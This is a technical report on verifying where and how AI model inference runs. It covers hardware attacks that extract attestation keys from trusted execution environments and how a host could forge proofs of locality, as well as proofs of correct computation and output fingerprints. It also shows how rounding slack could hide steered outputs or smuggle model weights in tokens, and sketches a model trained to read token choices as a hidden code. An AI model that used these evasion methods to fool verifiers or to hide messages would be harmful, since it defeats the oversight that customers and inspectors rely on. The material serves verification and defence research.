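| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory type | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
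| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The Battering RAM attack tampers with memory using an interposer that behaves normally while the machine starts. The interposer then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old data (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, where several of the researchers are based, says the attack bypassed software fixes that Intel and AMD had made after the team's earlier attack in 2024.

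WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the traffic. They work because server TEEs encrypt memory *deterministically*, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can't decrypt the text but can recognise when a value repeats. The researchers could reconstruct the signing key by matching the values the processor reads during a signing operation against a dictionary of known ones. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, did not have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel changed the encryption for servers to expand protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

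SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key. TEE.fail extracted the PCK, which is higher in the chain, from a machine that had the best possible status in Intel's checks. With that key, Chuang and colleagues could sign their own attestation keys and produce TDX reports for software running outside any TEE. According to the Ritual developer's post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, and the researchers' forged report passed at the highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsense.

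Intel and AMD replied that such attacks are outside what their products are meant to prevent. Intel declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and kept to that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations. Customers might reasonably have expected more, at least from TDX, because an older Intel white paper says that TDX strengthens the defence against limited forms of physical attack, such as capturing and aliasing (redirecting) memory contents.

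Some newer Intel processors have an optional mode that helps against Battering RAM. In this mode, the processor stores a short check value with each line of memory to detect changes to the data (Intel 2026). An observer can still read the traffic, and Intel lists the processor families with this mode among those affected by TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it could not fix the encryption on current processors with an update. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026. In practice, the main response has been to check who controls the machine.

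Good physical security would not have stopped every recent attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method for extracting the secret from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. A host is well placed to attempt such an attack because it already controls most of the software on its servers.

### What one stolen key permits

A host that has extracted a PCK can forge a proof of locality without breaking the seal. The host writes an ordinary program that imitates the sealing agent and generates a key pair for it. It signs a false attestation containing the published hashes of the real agent and operating system, the customer's nonce, and the imitation agent's public key. The customer checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt. The host decrypts the prompt, forwards it to a larger model elsewhere, and returns that model's answer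 with two signed statements that give invented sealing times and a correct hash of the answer.

All of the customer's checks succeed. Single-use keys do not help because the imitation agent can keep copies of them, and publishing the agent's code does not help because the machine isn't running it. The host needs to attack only one processor to sign as many certificates as it likes.

Binding the attestation to a known machine limits the damage from keys extracted from other machines. Intel's certificate connects the PCK to a particular chip, so if a criminal extracts a key from a server at home, that server's ID will not be on a cloud provider's list. But the host of an AI service may own machines that are on the list, and it could attach an interposer to one, extract the key, remove the interposer and start using the server again. If someone discovers this, the verifier can reject that chip's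 signatures, but until then the forged certificates look the same as genuine ones.

Intel and AMD leave protection against physical attacks to the data centre's owner, which is reasonable for many uses of a TEE. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company mostly worries about other tenants, criminals and the occasional dishonest employee. When the claim to be proved is locality, however, the suspect is often the owner. An attestation is then good evidence only if the verifier has another reason to think that the owner hasn't opened the machine.

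### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI chips that would stay trustworthy in their owner's hands. The design, called FlexHEG, would put each AI chip in a protective enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a *guarantee processor*. The memory would be inside as well, so an attacker would have to get through the enclosure before attaching an interposer. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would erase its secret keys and could also disable the AI chip permanently.

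Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, consider several ways for the guarantee processor to observe the AI chip. The processor could plug into a spare slot and read the chip's memory, but a sophisticated host might be able to falsify what it reads. For stronger guarantees, they propose an *interlock*, in which the guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes into and out of the AI chip. It can then check the data directly, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip's internal operation. One way to build an interlock is to replace the network interface controller, which connects the chip to the network. An outside company might be able to do this without the chipmaker's help.

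A guarantee processor in this position could also enforce an inward seal. It would let the prompt through, block all further input until the AI chip had produced its answer, and sign a hash of that answer. This would be more secure than using a software agent, because even a workload that took over the operating system could not reopen the connection. The seal would work only if the interlock covered every path into the enclosure, including the fast links between AI chips.

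Such a device is not available to buy. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that if a chipmaker built the mechanism into its own designs, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Retrofitting would be faster, but an attacker might find it easier to separate the added parts from the chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists guarantee processors among the technologies that still need research and lack working prototypes. Ansari also notes that no published work has addressed how much performance a chip would lose if all its data passed through another processor.

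### Could two rival states trust the same chip?

Petrie and colleagues argue that rival states need something like a shared chip because they are unlikely to agree on a human inspector, who would have to see model weights and other secrets. A guarantee processor could examine the data in place and release only an agreed conclusion, such as that a training run stayed below a certain size. Both sides could study its open design and would monitor its manufacture.

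However, a public design does not prove that the finished chip follows it, and one altered circuit could undo the guarantee. Researchers are studying ways to image a chip without damaging it and to derive keys from tiny physical variations in the silicon, but the Ritual developer expects complete hardware of this kind to take years.

Another difficulty is that, according to Sakurai, the maker of a TEE knows either the key that signs attestations or the secret behind that key. The Ritual developer speculates that the US government could secretly order Intel or AMD to hand over such keys. A Chinese inspector who received an Intel-signed statement about an American data centre would have to trust that this had not happened. If two states built a new chip together, they would need a way to create keys that neither could copy.

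States may also worry that the guarantee processor would give a rival control over their computers. In one version of the proposal, the processor would disable the AI chip unless it received an approved update every few months. This off-switch would help enforce a treaty, but a government might hesitate to depend on such a chip for important systems. Proving locality doesn't require an off-switch, because the certificate describes a session that has already ended. Petrie and Aarne say that verification needs only a *tamper-evident* enclosure, one that shows signs of having been opened. Leaving out the off-switch would probably make the device easier for both sides to accept.

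Ansari also prefers tamper evidence and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies nuclear agreements. The aim is to make cheating likely to be noticed, since no enclosure can resist a determined state forever. This suits limits on training better than it suits locality. Suppose an inspector examines a random 1% of the enclosures in a data centre. If the host has opened 500 of them to train a forbidden model, the chance of finding at least one is

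$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

But the host needs to open only one enclosure to forge proofs of locality, and the same inspection would have a 1% chance of finding it. The inspector could make one stolen key much less useful by randomly choosing which device has to answer each test prompt, though an ordinary customer can seldom choose the device. An inspector who does not want to rely on any chip in the host's servers could instead tap the data centre's network cables.

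## Can a proof of correct computation take the place of isolation?

A seal and an attestation both rely on hardware in the host's building. A proof of correct computation relies on mathematics instead, so the verifier doesn't need to trust a chip or its manufacturer.

Suppose that before a customer sends a prompt, the host has committed to a program $f$ and its weights $W$. The customer then supplies the prompt $x$ and a random seed $r$, from which the program derives all its random choices. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves the claim

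$$y = f(W, x, r).$$

Only one text $y$ satisfies this equation. If an outside party sends the host a different answer, the host can't produce a valid proof for it. If the outside party sends the right answer, this can save the host work, but the customer still receives exactly what an isolated machine would have produced.

Language models are often sped up by *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts several *tokens* (words or parts of words) and the large model checks them together, replacing any that it would not have chosen itself. With a fixed seed, the final text is the same as it would have been without the small model, even if the small model runs in another country. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) considers a host that gets a whole reply from a cheap model and then runs the advertised model over it. Song counts this as legitimate if every token in the final text follows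 the agreed sampling rule.

A forwarded answer still wasn't computed locally, but a customer who cares only about the content of accepted answers doesn't need to know where the computation happened.

The argument fails if the host can choose any part of the equation after reading the prompt. The host could retrain the model to give an outsider's answer, commit to the new weights, and produce a valid proof that they give that answer. It could also put the outsider's answer in hidden instructions alongside the prompt. For this reason, Song's design requires the host to commit to its hidden prompts together with the weights.

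The proof should also cover the rule for ending a reply. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one, according to Solberg. An outsider could use this to remove a warning from the end of a reply. Sable prevents this by including the stopping rule in the proof.

### Where, when and by whom

Song writes that the proof shows possession of a compliant *trace* (a record of the computation's intermediate values), not "which GPU executed what". The host could produce the proof a week after the answer. Song argues that this wouldn't save the host any computing, because recreating the trace takes at least as much computation as honest inference.

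This leaves a large gap for an inspector, because the host could answer the prompts elsewhere, use the inspected data centre to train a forbidden model, and still hand over proofs that all pass verification.

The method also requires the host to declare a program. The host can keep the weights secret, but FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports. If the host refuses to declare any program, there is no equation to prove, though a sealing agent could still certify the workload.

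Models that search the web are a borderline case. The host can record each page as part of the input, and the proof then shows that the model computed its answer from that input. But someone outside wrote the page and could have changed it after the customer asked the question. Song's design does not guarantee that results from external tools are true.

### From a model to a proof

Checking a *succinct* proof takes much less work than running the original computation. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so the host can keep its weights private. Making and using a proof involves four steps: commit, encode, prove and verify.

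The host first commits to the weights with a *Merkle tree*. It divides them into blocks, hashes each block, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. It can later reveal any block by supplying that block and the neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root. For a billion blocks, it supplies about 30 hashes.

Next, someone has to write the model as equations, or *constraints*. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime $p$, so a number that reaches $p$ starts again from zero, as hours do on a clock. Additions and multiplications translate directly. For steps such as rounding, the host must show that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. In Sable, processing one sequence of 16,384 tokens with a 32-billion-weight model requires about 700 billion of these lookups.

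Checking every equation separately would take as long as running the model. Random checks are much faster. For example, to confirm that two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ multiply to give $C$, a verifier can pick a random vector $v$ and compare

$$A(Bv) \quad \text{with} \quad Cv.$$

This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications instead of the ordinary method's $n^3$. If $C$ is wrong, the two sides agree with probability at most $1/p$. Sable uses a related method, the *sumcheck protocol*, to reduce a claim about a whole layer to claims about a few values. Sable works backwards through the layers from the output to the prompt.

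The host must not know the random choices before it has committed to its intermediate values, or it could prepare false values that pass the checks. When no verifier is present to make the choices, the host derives them by hashing everything it has sent so far, so changing any value changes the choices. The verifier later repeats the hashing and compares the few remaining values with the commitments.

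### What proofs cost in late 2026

According to Rothblum, writing for the proof company Succinct, proving a computation with the best general-purpose proof systems takes ten thousand to a million times as much computation as simply running it. Systems designed for language models now need much less extra computation.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion weights | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active per token |
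| Proving speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 110 tokens per second |
| Cost relative to ordinary inference | About 90 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB | 19 MB |
| Time to check it | 19 seconds on one processor core | 17 seconds on 24 threads |
| Longest input tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The FlashProve speeds and costs come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Committing to Maverick's weights takes another 39 minutes, but the host can reuse the commitment for about 16 million requests. Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

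Some systems are slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times of 104 seconds for the small version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for the large one, on an ordinary processor and with only 16 tokens of context.

The two systems in the table also prove different things. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the goal as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser criterion. Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choices, for about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model completely. Sable therefore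 suits models whose weights are already public.

### Whole numbers in place of decimals

Computers usually run language models in *floating-point* arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the chosen token. Sable and FlashProve avoid this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so every correct run gives the same result. The host then has to serve that version to its customers.

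The replacement is slightly less accurate. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

An honest host that keeps serving the ordinary model will almost always fail the exact check. FlashProve's version disagrees with the ordinary model at 6.8% of positions on one test text. If the disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match at every position with probability $0.932^{100}$, or about 0.1%. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched at every position. A looser check would accept those replies, but it would also accept other texts, and an outsider could choose among them.

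Song's system checks the floating-point numbers directly and allows a small rounding error in each operation. It is at an earlier stage, and a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) also proposes checking floating-point arithmetic directly, but for training runs, and estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

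### When a constraint is missing

A proof shows only that some set of values satisfies the constraints. If the programmer has left out a constraint, incorrect values may satisfy the rest.

Suppose $p$ is 7 and the model has to multiply 3 by 4. The correct result is 12, but 12 and 5 are equal modulo 7, so a host could claim that the result is 5. The system needs an extra constraint for each step to keep numbers from exceeding $p$. Sable's prime is about $2^{31}$, and some sums inside a language model can reach $2^{30}$, which leaves a margin of only about a factor of two.

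Solberg tested this by writing forgeries. One made a false claim about how a small test model had scaled certain numbers, which changed every token the model generated. Sable rejects this forgery, but would have accepted it if a constraint had been slightly weaker. Another forged proof passed only after Solberg removed a single bound from the prover and verifier.

A host that found such a gap could return an outsider's answer with a proof that passes every check. To reduce this risk, FlashProve uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol accepts only true claims. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The release includes a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean, which agreed on every test proof. A customer could run both when an answer is important.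 The program that makes the proofs needs less scrutiny for this purpose, because a mistake in it can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim.

### Checking one path through the model

Some methods require much less computation because they check only part of the work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the host commits to the trace with a Merkle tree, then reveals a few values that the verifier picks at random.

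A neural network consists of layers of *neurons*. Each neuron $j$ takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a simple function $\phi$:

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer. The host reveals its value $a_j$, its weights, and the values that feed into it, and the verifier recomputes $a_j$ from them. The verifier then picks one of the feeding neurons at random and does the same, layer by layer, back to the prompt. The check covers every layer because two different models often behave almost identically in their early layers, so a simpler check of one random neuron could easily miss the difference.

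To test the method, Anchuri and colleagues trained two image classifiers with the same architecture, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They showed both models 3,522 pictures of dogs and tested 50 random paths per picture. For each path, they measured how much the values of the first model's neurons changed when their inputs came from the second model. A perfect match would give zero, and the smallest average they found was 0.070. When they compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the version before chat training, the smallest difference was about 0.013. They also tried to forge traces by adjusting the values to fit the real model. In about 3.5 million path checks, no forgery got below 0.373.

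The host took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace. On the same computer, zkLLM, an older system that proves the whole computation, took 388 seconds for the same model. The path method's proof was larger, 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB, and it reveals some of the weights.

These tests mostly concern a host that runs a different model. A host that runs the right model but changes a single value is much harder to catch. For example, if an outsider wants a particular next token, the host could raise only that token's score in the last layer. Anchuri and colleagues show that checking a single path detects one altered neuron in a layer of $N$ neurons with probability at most $1/N$. For 4,096 neurons, the width of Llama-2-7B's hidden layers, a 95% chance of detection would take about 12,300 paths. At 3.4 MB each, the paths could total 42 GB, three times the size of the model. Anchuri and colleagues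 leave protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem.

### Fingerprints and recomputation

A verifier who has the weights can check the output by running the model again. This takes fewer resources than generating the output did. A model generates a reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, but a verifier who has the full text can process all the positions in parallel. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measured the resources needed for verification at about 1% of those used for the original generation.

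*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of check with a compact fingerprint of the original run. For every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and stores them as a polynomial with 128 coefficients that encodes each activation's position and value. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed for the full set of activations. The verifier runs the model over the same text and checks whether its activations are close enough to the recorded ones. It doesn't require an exact match because different GPUs round differently.

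Ong and colleagues tested the method on three models, using conversations from a public dataset and changing the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. The method detected every change and raised no false alarms, even when the host and verifier used different types of GPU.

These error rates don't cover the case that matters most for locality. A host could get the entire reply from an outside model, run the advertised model over it, and record a genuine fingerprint. The fingerprint would show that the advertised model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. To rule this out, the verifier also has to check each token against the one the model would have generated with the agreed seed.

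Recomputation requires someone who can see both the weights and the prompt, so the two sides have to agree on who that is and where the machine is located. The verifier also has to actually run the recomputation. Wang and colleagues point out that if nearly all hosts are honest, a paid verifier can skip the calculation and report no problems. Their system makes each verifier commit to its own intermediate values and then reveal a random sample of them.

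### Checking a random sample

A verifier can save more by checking only some of the outputs. The host commits to every input and output, and the verifier then selects each output with probability $s$. If the host has altered $m$ outputs, and a check always reveals an alteration, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1 - s)^m.$$

With $s = 0.001$ and 3,000 altered outputs, this is $1 - 0.999^{3000}$, or about 95%. If the host has altered only one output, it is 0.1%.

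Sampling can therefore deter a host that replaces a model in bulk to save money, especially if the penalty is high. It proves nothing about an output that the verifier did not select. An outsider who changes one important answer has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught.

Song samples the work within a single reply. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is bad, $k$ random checks find some of it with probability $1 - (1-\sigma)^k$. With the default threshold of $\sigma = 0.5$, Song needs 105 checks for each of three kinds of error. A host that replaces just under half the tokens in every reply would stay below the threshold and could pass. To catch one changed token in a reply of 1,000 with the same confidence, the verifier would need about 73,000 checks, so checking every token would be easier.

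Sampling could make even very expensive proofs affordable. An estimate published in 2026 assumes that proving a token costs a million times as much as generating it, roughly what its author had measured on tiny models. If a data centre sets aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it can cover

$$\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{6}} = 10^{-9}$$

of its tokens, or one in a billion. A host that altered a billion tokens would then have a 63% chance of being caught.

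Specialists later pointed out that this estimate leaves out the context. A model's next token depends on all the text before it, so the proof has to cover that text too. With a context of 10,000 tokens, each proof takes 10,000 times more computation, and the same budget covers only one token in ten trillion.

The newer systems make this problem much smaller. Sable's factor of 90 already includes the context, for a request with 4,080 tokens of prompt and 16 of reply. If a data centre used 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it could prove about one such request in 90,000. A host would then have to alter about 270,000 such requests before its chance of being caught reached 95%. A customer who needs assurance about a particular answer would still have to ask for a proof of it.

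## How much outside influence can fit into randomness and rounding error?

A verifier who reruns a model and allows for rounding error has to accept more than one text, which gives an outsider some room to choose. The *slack* of an output is the number of bits that the declared computation and the recorded inputs leave open. If the verifier would accept any text in a set $A$, the slack is

$$k = \log_2 |A|.$$

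If only one text is acceptable, the slack is zero.

### Why the same prompt gives different texts

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and a sampling program then uses the scores to choose a token. The sampling program in vLLM, a popular system for serving models, adds a random number to each score and chooses the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

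Here $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $g_i$ is its random number, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how varied the text is. The random numbers come from the agreed seed, so the verifier can regenerate them.

With a fixed seed, only one text should be acceptable, but the scores can still vary because rounding depends on the order of the additions. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a graphics processor adding four numbers. If the processor is working on one request, it splits the sum between two units and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If it is working on four requests, both units are already busy, so each sum stays on one unit, which adds the numbers from left to right as $((a+b)+c)+d$.

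Suppose the processor keeps three significant digits and the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. The split sum is 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The left-to-right sum is 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 as the processor adds it.

A server's *batch size*, the number of requests it processes together, changes constantly with demand. In 2025, the US company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, identified these changes as the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names batch size as the largest source of variation. The order of additions also depends on the chip and on the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation on it.

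Rounding differences are tiny, but they can change a token, and one changed token can alter the rest of the reply. Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times to the model Qwen3-235B and got 80 different replies, even with the temperature at zero so that sampling added no randomness.

### Hiding a choice behind rounding error

Suppose a customer asks whether a contract allows early termination, and the verifier calculates these values for the first word of the reply at temperature 1.

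| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4.200 | 0.300 | 4.500 |
| No | 3.600 | 0.895 | 4.495 |
| Maybe | 2.100 | 0.500 | 2.600 |

The verifier expects "yes". If the host returns "no", it can say that its chip rounded differently, which is believable because the two answers are only 0.005 apart. The host might be telling the truth, or an outsider might have asked for "no". The same excuse would not work for "maybe", which is 1.9 behind.

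Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, turned this gap into a test called Token-DiFR. The verifier runs the host's text through a trusted copy of the model and regenerates the random numbers from the agreed seed. At each position, the verifier compares the host's token $t^*$ with the token $\hat t$ that has the highest total:

$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}$$

The score is zero if the tokens match, and the test caps very large scores so that a few can't dominate the average. At every position, the verifier uses the host's text so far as context, because otherwise it would be comparing two unrelated texts after one mismatch.

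The size of the gap the verifier has to tolerate depends heavily on the equipment. Karvonen and colleagues checked the output of Qwen3-30B-A3B on an NVIDIA H200, a newer chip than the A100. The last column leaves out the few tokens that the verifier's sampling settings would have excluded.

| How the host ran the model | Tokens that matched | 99.9% of gaps were at most |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of chip and same software | Almost 100% | 0.01 |
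| Four A100s | 98% | 0.75 |
| One A100 | 97% | 4.02 |
| Same type of chip, different software | 95% | 5.24 |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 6.70 |

A verifier with matching equipment could set the limit at 0.01, which would accept "no" but reject "maybe". If the host used a single A100, the limit would have to be about 4 to accept 99.9% of honestly generated tokens, and it would then accept "maybe" too. The two smaller models in the study varied much less between set-ups.

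Even with the wrong seed, 85% of the tokens matched, because at most positions the model gives almost all the probability to one token. An outsider therefore has real choices at only a small share of positions, and the verifier has to look for deviations there.

Karvonen and colleagues averaged the scores over many tokens. With about 300 tokens, they could reliably detect a host that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory at lower precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. At these lengths, the test applies to a whole batch of replies and can't rule out outside influence on any single one.

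One of their experiments resembles what a careful outsider might do. For 1% of tokens, they made the sampling program pick at random between the two highest-scoring tokens, regardless of their scores. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and a mixture of honest set-ups for comparison, the average score did not reveal the tampering, but a statistic that counted only the largest deviations did, given 10,000 tokens. An outsider who chose 1% of those tokens would already have made about 100 choices between two options, which is up to 100 bits of influence.

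### Measuring slack to prevent theft

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured slack for a different purpose. They consider an attacker who controls a company's servers and smuggles out a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary replies. To avoid detection, the attacker has to choose each token from the set $A_t$ that the verifier would accept at that position. A reply of $n$ tokens can then carry at most

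$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 |A_t| \text{ bits}.$$

The verifier accepts a token if honest rounding error is likely enough to produce it under the fixed seed. The estimate of that likelihood wrongly gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst rating, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second test. In their main result, a token that fails the likelihood test but is among the model's eight highest-scoring tokens counts as suspicious and can carry at most 3 bits. A token that fails both tests counts as dangerous.

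The experiment used replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 real user prompts, generated by four models with 3 to 30 billion weights. The models were served with vLLM, on chips the paper does not name. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker could use less than 0.5% of the capacity of an unchecked reply. An unchecked token can carry about 16 bits, so the limit is about 0.08 bits per token. If a server sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

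The false-alarm rate is less clear because the paper's abstract puts it below $10^{-2}$, or 1%, while its list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$%, a hundred times lower. In a reply of 10,000 tokens, a rate of 1% would mean about 100 false alarms, and 0.01% about one. If a verifier gets used to ignoring alarms, an attacker gains up to 16 bits for each one ignored.

The result also depends on who controls the seed. If an attacker could try seeds until the model wrote a convenient text, the verifier would detect nothing, because every token would be correct for the final seed. This is the same kind of influence as choosing among repeated runs. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a limit on retries and a trusted generator that produces the seed and ties it to the request. They also assume that the attacker can't use timing or other side channels.

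### From theft to steering

Rinberg and colleagues measured outgoing information, but slack limits incoming influence by the same amount. Suppose an outsider sees the prompt and wants to change the reply. Whatever the outsider sends, the verifier will accept the final text only if it belongs to the set $A$. The outsider could get the same result by numbering the texts in $A$ and sending the number of one of them, which takes $k$ bits. Any influence that passes the check is therefore equivalent to a message of at most $k$ bits.

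However, stealing a model takes far more slack than steering its output. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so a thief needs a huge number of replies to extract it, and a 200-fold slowdown might make the theft pointless. An outsider who wants to change one answer needs only the slack in that answer.

A simple bound shows how much those bits can help. Let $q$ be the highest probability with which the machine inside the boundary can succeed at a task by itself, whatever program it runs. If the machine also receives $k$ bits of advice, its probability of success $p$ satisfies

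$$p \le 2^k q.$$

We can prove this by replacing the outsider's advice with $k$ coin tosses made inside the boundary. The tosses match the real advice with probability $2^{-k}$, and when they do, the machine performs as well as it would with the outsider's help. A machine working alone can therefore succeed with probability at least $2^{-k}p$. By the definition of $q$, $2^{-k}p \le q$, so $p \le 2^k q$.

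The bound holds however much computing power the outsider has. But $k$ must count every choice the outsider makes, including whether and when to send a signal.

| Task | Best chance alone | Limit with 1 bit | Limit with 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a yes-or-no question by guessing | $1/2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Pick the right option out of 1,024 by guessing | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-9}$ | 1 |
| Recover a random 256-bit key by guessing | $2^{-256}$ | $2^{-255}$ | $2^{-156}$ |

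**A long reply.** Suppose a verifier limits slack to 0.01 bits per token, an eighth of the limit that Rinberg and colleagues reached. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers then has

$$0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100 \text{ bits}$$

of slack. Six freely chosen tokens take about 96 bits, so 100 bits is enough to specify a short answer, such as a chess move, a name or a number.

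The outsider can't just insert those six tokens, because the verifier would reject them if they were improbable. But the outsider could influence close choices throughout the reasoning. A dishonest host could train the model to read those choices as a code for its answer. With an ordinary model, an outsider who had a copy could try different combinations of choices until one led to the desired answer. This might take a lot of computing, and it might fail, since the bound is only an upper limit. Even with all 100 bits, the machine still couldn't produce a secret 256-bit key.

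One bit is enough to reverse a yes-or-no answer. If "yes" and "no" are almost tied, as in the contract example, the outsider only has to influence that one token. Otherwise, the outsider can try to change the reasoning before it. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that rounding error leaves a choice, usually between two tokens, at about 2% of positions. A 500-token explanation would then have about 10 such positions and about $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ acceptable versions, and the outsider needs only one that ends with the opposite verdict.

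People are most likely to ask for a model's verdict when the case is close, which is also when a small change in the reasoning is most likely to change the verdict. If the evidence is overwhelming, perhaps no version of the reasoning would change it.

### Making every run identical

If every honest run gave the same numbers, the verifier could accept only one text, and the slack would be zero. Thinking Machines released *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and used them to run a small Qwen model with identical results each time.

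Estimates of the slowdown differ widely. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, estimates that the Thinking Machines kernels reduce *throughput*, the amount of text a server produces per second, by about 20%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant kernels. In one of their tests, generating the next token for 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4. *LLM-42* (2026) adds that if one customer needs a repeatable answer, every request in the batch has to use the slower kernels. In its example, this cut throughput by 56%.

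The Chinese developer DeepSeek did much better with kernels designed for its own model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports overhead that is minimal overall and negligible for batch-invariant text generation. For the attention step, in which the model looks back at earlier text, DeepSeek wrote two kernels that handle different loads but add in the same order. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service that lets anyone check a reply by rerunning it, also reports negligible overhead. The overhead therefore seems to depend mainly on how much work a company puts into its kernels, and that work may have to be repeated for each new model and chip.

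CoRun, the system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps most of the ordinary kernels. It processes each prompt alone, then generates text in fixed-size batches, filling empty places with dummy requests. The step that took 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant kernels took 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun's guarantee applies only while the chip, the software and the number of chips sharing the model stay the same.

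### Recording the conditions instead

Cankaya left the ordinary kernels in place and recorded the conditions under which they ran. Repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, if five things were the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the model was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Two A100s from different cloud companies gave the same numbers, as did an H100 and an H200, which share a design, but an A100 and an H100 gave different numbers. The results depended on how many other requests were in a batch, but never on their contents. The main exception to reproducibility was a type of kernel in which parallel calculations add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only model tested that gave varying results, and Cankaya traced this to such a kernel.

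The verifier doesn't need the same chip as the host. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. It reproduced the attention step of a small Qwen model on an A100 exactly, as well as a full pass through the model on short texts. On an H100, one operation gave a different result for a 100-token text because NVIDIA's software had switched to a proprietary kernel. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most of the leading models.

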